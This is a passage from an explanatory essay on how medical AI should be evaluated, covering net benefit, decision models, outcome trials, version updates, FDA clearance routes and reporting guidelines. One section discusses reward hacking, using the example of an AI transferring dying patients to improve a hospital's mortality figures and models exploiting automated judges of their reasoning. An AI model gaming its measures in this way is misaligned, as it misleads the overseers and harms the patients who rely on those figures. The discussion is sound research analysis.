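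Merlin and colleagues recommend stopping as soon as a link fails. If a new test is no more accurate than the old one and less safe, or if it doesn't change what doctors do and has no other advantage, there is no reason to review the treatment trials.

#### Decision models

A decision model turns the same chain into a simulation, often with costs, as in the forecast of bowel cancers for AI-assisted colonoscopy. Even an elaborate model can rest on crude assumptions about what doctors do. *Evidence synthesis and linkage for modelling the cost effectiveness of diagnostic tests* reviewed models of troponin tests for heart attacks, all of which assumed that every patient who tested positive received treatment. In the Scottish troponin trial, only about one in ten of the newly flagged patients received an extra drug or an angiogram. A model with that assumption could overstate the change in care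 for newly flagged patients about tenfold.

#### Change in management

Researchers can measure what doctors do much sooner than they can measure patients' health. They usually ask doctors to write down a treatment plan before the test and another afterwards. In a US registry of PET scans for cancer, described by Staub and colleagues, the scan changed the decision about whether to treat in more than a third of patients. Among patients whose first plan was a biopsy, the scan might have made about three-quarters of the biopsies unnecessary.

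Such figures probably exaggerate a test's influence. A doctor who knows a scan is coming may write "surgery" in the first plan without the caution a real decision would require. Recording the treatment patients actually receive is better, and randomizing patients to have the test or not is better still.

Even an actual change in treatment is weak evidence that a test improves patients' health. *Systematic review of the effects of care* cites an analysis of a large sample of randomized trials in which a test's effects on later tests and treatment did not correlate with its effects on patients. Yet *Linking the evidence* found that 41% of the test assessments it reviewed covered such intermediate results, while 48% reported accuracy alone and only 11% had evidence about health.

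#### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity don't show how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case. Net benefit, which Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, explain with the example of prostate biopsies, includes that judgment in the score:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ *N*) − (false positives ÷ *N*) × *p*ₜ ÷ (1 − *p*ₜ).

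Here *N* is the number of patients and *p*ₜ is the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor and patient would choose to act. A urologist who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. That urologist accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so each unnecessary biopsy counts one-ninth as much as a cancer found.

Suppose 100 men have raised PSA levels and 25 of them have a dangerous cancer. Biopsying everyone finds all 25 cancers but puts 75 men through an unnecessary procedure. Using a new blood marker to decide whom to biopsy would reduce the number of biopsies to 72, 22 in men with a dangerous cancer and 50 in men without. This would miss three dangerous cancers and avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies.

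| Threshold | Net benefit of biopsying everyone | Net benefit of using the marker | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.1% | 19.4% | Biopsy everyone |
| 10% | 16.7% | 16.4% | Biopsy everyone |
| 20% | 6.3% | 9.5% | Use the marker |

A net benefit of 16.4% is equivalent to finding 16.4 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The marker becomes the better choice at a threshold of about 11%, so it suits men who strongly dislike biopsies but not those who most fear missing a cancer. We can't tell this from its sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33%.

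Net benefit also detects errors in predicted risks that AUROC misses. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten. The ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But a man with a 40% risk of a dangerous cancer would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

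The effect of treatment enters the calculation only through the risk threshold for treating. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. It is worth taking only if a patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at that risk the drug prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Setting the threshold therefore requires knowing how well treatment works in the patients concerned, which is usually unknown for newly detected disease.

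In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers and raised seven more false alarms, so AI would have the higher net benefit at any plausible threshold. But the calculation would count a harmless tumour the same as a deadly one. Net benefit summarizes agreement with labels better than overall accuracy does, but it can't reveal overdiagnosis if the label is only "cancer".

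### Which AI systems need an outcome study?

When an AI is meant to do an expert's job more cheaply, agreement with the expert can be better evidence than a trial. Suppose a hospital wants software to read ECGs in place of a cardiologist. In a test on 10,000 patients, the two disagree about 20. If a wrong reading raises a patient's risk of death by at most ten percentage points, switching to the software could cause at most two deaths among the 10,000, even if the cardiologist was right every time. If 5% of the patients would have died anyway, a randomized trial would need nearly 19 million people in each arm to detect a difference that small.

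This reasoning requires that doctors respond to the software as they would to the cardiologist. It also requires that few of the disagreements involve serious cases, which can't be determined from the overall agreement rate. An AI that disagrees with the cardiologist on 50 of 10,000 ECGs agrees 99.5% of the time, but if only 100 of the ECGs show a dangerous rhythm, it might be missing half of them.

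The same limit applies to benefits. Software that disagrees with cardiologists about 20 patients in 10,000 can't save more than two lives by reading ECGs better than they do, although it could also help by being faster or by serving clinics without a cardiologist. So a developer who claims that an AI is much better than experts is also claiming that it often disagrees with them. An impartial adjudicator can help show whether the AI or the experts are right, but not whether acting on the AI's answer helps patients.

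An AI that flags people whom experts would not flag usually needs an outcome study. The network that predicts sudden cardiac death is a clear example, because the trials that showed defibrillators work selected patients by other criteria, so they don't establish whether the people it flags would benefit. AI that finds more small polyps is a less extreme case, because doctors know that removing some polyps prevents cancer, but not how much removing the additional ones helps.

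For some systems, whether labels are enough depends on which cases the system finds. A program that finds atrial fibrillation on ordinary ECGs may catch cases that a doctor overlooked, and existing trials of anticoagulants probably apply to those patients. A watch that records the heart for months will also find brief episodes, and the LOOP trial gives a reason to doubt that treating these prevents many strokes. The program and the watch could have the same sensitivity and specificity on the same labelled tracings.

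### Models that change faster than trials finish

The most practical objection to outcome studies is that the AI being tested may be out of date before the results appear, as GPT-4o was in the second Kenyan trial. In a trial that follows patients for ten years, the software would be superseded many times before the trial ended.

The criteria for comparing an old test with a new one also apply to two versions of an AI. Suppose a trial shows that acting on version 1's alerts saves lives. In the comparison group, whose doctors saw no alerts, version 1 flagged 1,000 patients. The developer runs version 2 on that group's stored records. If it flags 950 of those 1,000 patients and 50 others, the trial's result probably still holds for most patients version 2 would flag. If it flags 500 of them and 1,500 others, the developer needs new outcome data.

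The comparison group's records are the right records to use because alerts had not changed those patients' care. Researchers can also see how the additional patients fared, but not how they would have fared with an alert.

This check is harder for a language model that gives written advice. Two versions can recommend the same drug with different confidence, and a clinician might follow one and ignore the other. Experts would have to compare the answers, and a small trial of how clinicians respond might still be needed.

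A second answer is to keep the trial running while the software changes. A group of hospitals could randomize patients continuously, introduce each new version as it becomes available, and compare patients treated with it to others treated during the same months. Reliably detecting a fall in deaths as small as the one in the Taiwanese ECG alert trial takes about 12,000 patients in each group. Hospitals that enrolled 4,000 patients a month could evaluate a version separately if it stayed in use for six months. If developers replaced it after three, researchers would have to combine versions, and good results from one could hide bad results from another.

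The objection that outcome studies take too long is weaker when the main obstacle to better outcomes lies outside the software. In the English chest X-ray trial, a more accurate AI would not have shortened the wait for a CT scan, so the trial is still useful for learning how hospitals need to change.

### Rare harms and noisy outcomes

Outcome studies are also poor at detecting rare disasters. If none of 10,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular fatal error, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Among ten million patients, that rate would mean 3,000 deaths.

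Labels are more useful than outcomes for catching dangerous advice, provided that experts can recognize the danger. A recommendation of ten times the safe dose is wrong even if the doctor notices it and the patient survives, and expert review can catch it before anyone is hurt. Developers can also test thousands of invented cases designed to provoke dangerous answers, which no one could ethically do with real patients.

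Common outcomes can be uninformative too. Most of Penda's patients in Kenya soon felt better despite frequent treatment errors, so a clinician who learned only from recoveries would have little reason to correct most of those errors.

### Good results by unacceptable means

An AI may also achieve a good result in a way that nobody would approve of. One rewarded for reducing deaths on a hospital's wards could learn to recommend transferring dying patients elsewhere, which would improve the hospital's figures without reducing the total number of deaths.

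Stuhlmüller and Byun made a general version of this argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They worked at Ought, a research organization building AI to assist with reasoning. They contrasted outcome-based systems, where training rewards whatever produces a good final result, with process-based systems, where people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each step.

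They preferred the second approach to training on outcomes for two main reasons. For some tasks, such as long-range forecasting or policy advice, the outcome arrives too late to train on. A powerful system trained on a measurable outcome might learn to manipulate the measurement, and people who checked only the result might not notice.

Later experiments gave this view partial support. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained language models on school mathematics problems. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many correct answers as supervising the steps, and required less labelling. But to make the reasoning correct too, the researchers needed feedback on the steps or a model that imitated it. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found a larger advantage for step feedback on harder problems. They trained one model to score each step and another to score whole solutions,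 then used each to choose among many attempted answers. The model that scored steps chose a correct answer for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the model that scored whole solutions.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reached a different conclusion in 2025, when it trained its R1 model mainly by rewarding correct final answers and achieved strong results in mathematics and programming. Its researchers reported that reasoning steps were hard to define and hard to check, and that a model could easily exploit an automatic judge of them. Supervising the steps therefore does not remove the risk of gaming, because the supervisor's approval is also a score that the model can learn to exploit.

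Process supervision, like expert labeling, is limited by what experts already know. If doctors approve only reasoning they already accept, they may reject an AI that has found something new, such as the slurred R wave that cardiologists had overlooked. Doctors themselves learn from results as well as instruction. Kaul and Khurshid point out that US physicians spend about as long in residency as in medical school, and that during residency they see what happens to the patients they treat. General-purpose medical language models learn almost entirely from sources other than patient outcomes, such as publications, guidelines and patients' notes.

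The objection applies much more to training than to evaluation. A model trained on an outcome gets thousands of chances to find a loophole in how researchers measure it, while a finished model in a randomized trial gets none unless it learned about the measure earlier. But if a company repeatedly keeps the version with the best hospital figures, it is in effect training on those figures, though more slowly. Hospitals can reduce the risk by setting limits on what an AI may recommend and measuring outcomes only for systems that stay within them.

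### Rolling out and monitoring AI in stages

Developers can work up to a large trial in stages. They can first run the software on current patients without showing staff its answers, and compare those answers with labels and later events. A few hospitals can then use it under close observation, to see whether staff understand the results and act on them. If that goes well, other hospitals can start using it in random order, so researchers can compare those using the software with those still waiting.

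Experts quoted by AuntMinnie recommend something similar for medical devices, with a study of at least 500 patients before US clearance and a multicentre trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. That would be a large improvement on current practice, but even the larger trial would be too small to detect most effects on deaths. A trial with 1,000 patients in each arm could reliably detect a fall in the death rate from 10% to about 6.5%, but most useful tests probably have a much smaller effect.

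Monitoring can provide the larger samples. A hospital network with 100,000 eligible patients a year could withhold alerts from a random 5% of them. Comparing those 5,000 patients with the other 95,000 would be about as informative as a trial with 9,500 in each group. Withholding alerts would be ethical only while there was real doubt about whether they helped. Without a comparison group, the network could watch for sudden changes in how many patients the software flags or how often staff respond, but it could easily mistake the effects of other changes in care for effects of the AI.

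### What regulators and reporting guidelines require

US regulators seldom require evidence that an AI device improves patients' health. The company IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) had gone through the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Another 40 had used the De Novo route, for new kinds of device, and 21 had premarket approval, for devices that need the strictest controls.

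According to an FDA draft guidance reproduced by Innolitics, an AI device can be equivalent to an older device without AI if, among other conditions, both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

Substantial equivalence resembles Lord, Irwig and Simes's first criterion, since both depend on a new product being like an old one. But their argument also requires proof that treating the patients found by the old test benefits them, which clearance does not require. An AI could be equivalent to a device that was equivalent to an earlier one, without anyone having shown that any of them helped patients. Small differences can also accumulate. If five devices followed the original, and each gave the same answer as its predecessor for 98% of patients, the last could disagree with the original for as many as 10%.

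Some people in radiology consider even this route too demanding. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a petition to exempt some radiology AI from it, on the grounds that the route is poorly suited to fast-changing software and leads manufacturers to offer limited versions of their products in the United States. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the proposal, and that the agency rejected the petition's arguments. One of its reasons was that clearing one device doesn't show that the manufacturer will develop the next one equally well.

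The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a plan for updates with its original application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. According to IntuitionLabs, the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. Such a plan could include the comparison between versions described above and require new outcome data if the software began to flag different patients.

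These rules don't cover all medical AI, because the FDA regulates only some health applications of AI as devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). In January 2026 the agency updated its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a device. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, reports that the update could allow wider use of language models in radiology. *AI as health care*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes lighter oversight of tools whose reasoning a clinician can review independently, and says the FDA plans new frameworks for evaluating how devices perform in real use. Relying on clinicians' review assumes that they will notice the software's mistakes, which a study of the software alone can't establish.

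Public funders can demand more evidence than regulators do. In Australia, assessors for the Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC) look for direct evidence that a test improves health, and use linked evidence when direct evidence is missing or inadequate. A country can therefore let hospitals buy an AI but refuse to pay for its use until someone shows a benefit.

Reporting guidelines tell researchers what to disclose about a study, but not which kind of study to run. Three of them cover successive stages of testing medical AI:

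- STARD-AI is for accuracy studies. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added 18 new or modified items to the STARD 2015 checklist after consulting more than 240 people. Researchers should describe their data, how they evaluated the AI, and any concerns about bias. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* also asks for the AI's intended use and how it fits into existing work.
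- DECIDE-AI (2022) is for the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI with real patients. It covers how people use the system, what errors occur, and whether the software changes during the study.
- CONSORT-AI (2020) is for randomized trials. It asks researchers to state which version of the AI they tested, what skills its users needed, how they handled poor-quality data, and how they analysed its errors.

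Another hospital needs these details to judge whether a trial's result applies to the software it is considering. If the trial report omits the version number, for example, the hospital cannot check whether the product now on sale flags the same patients as the one in the trial.
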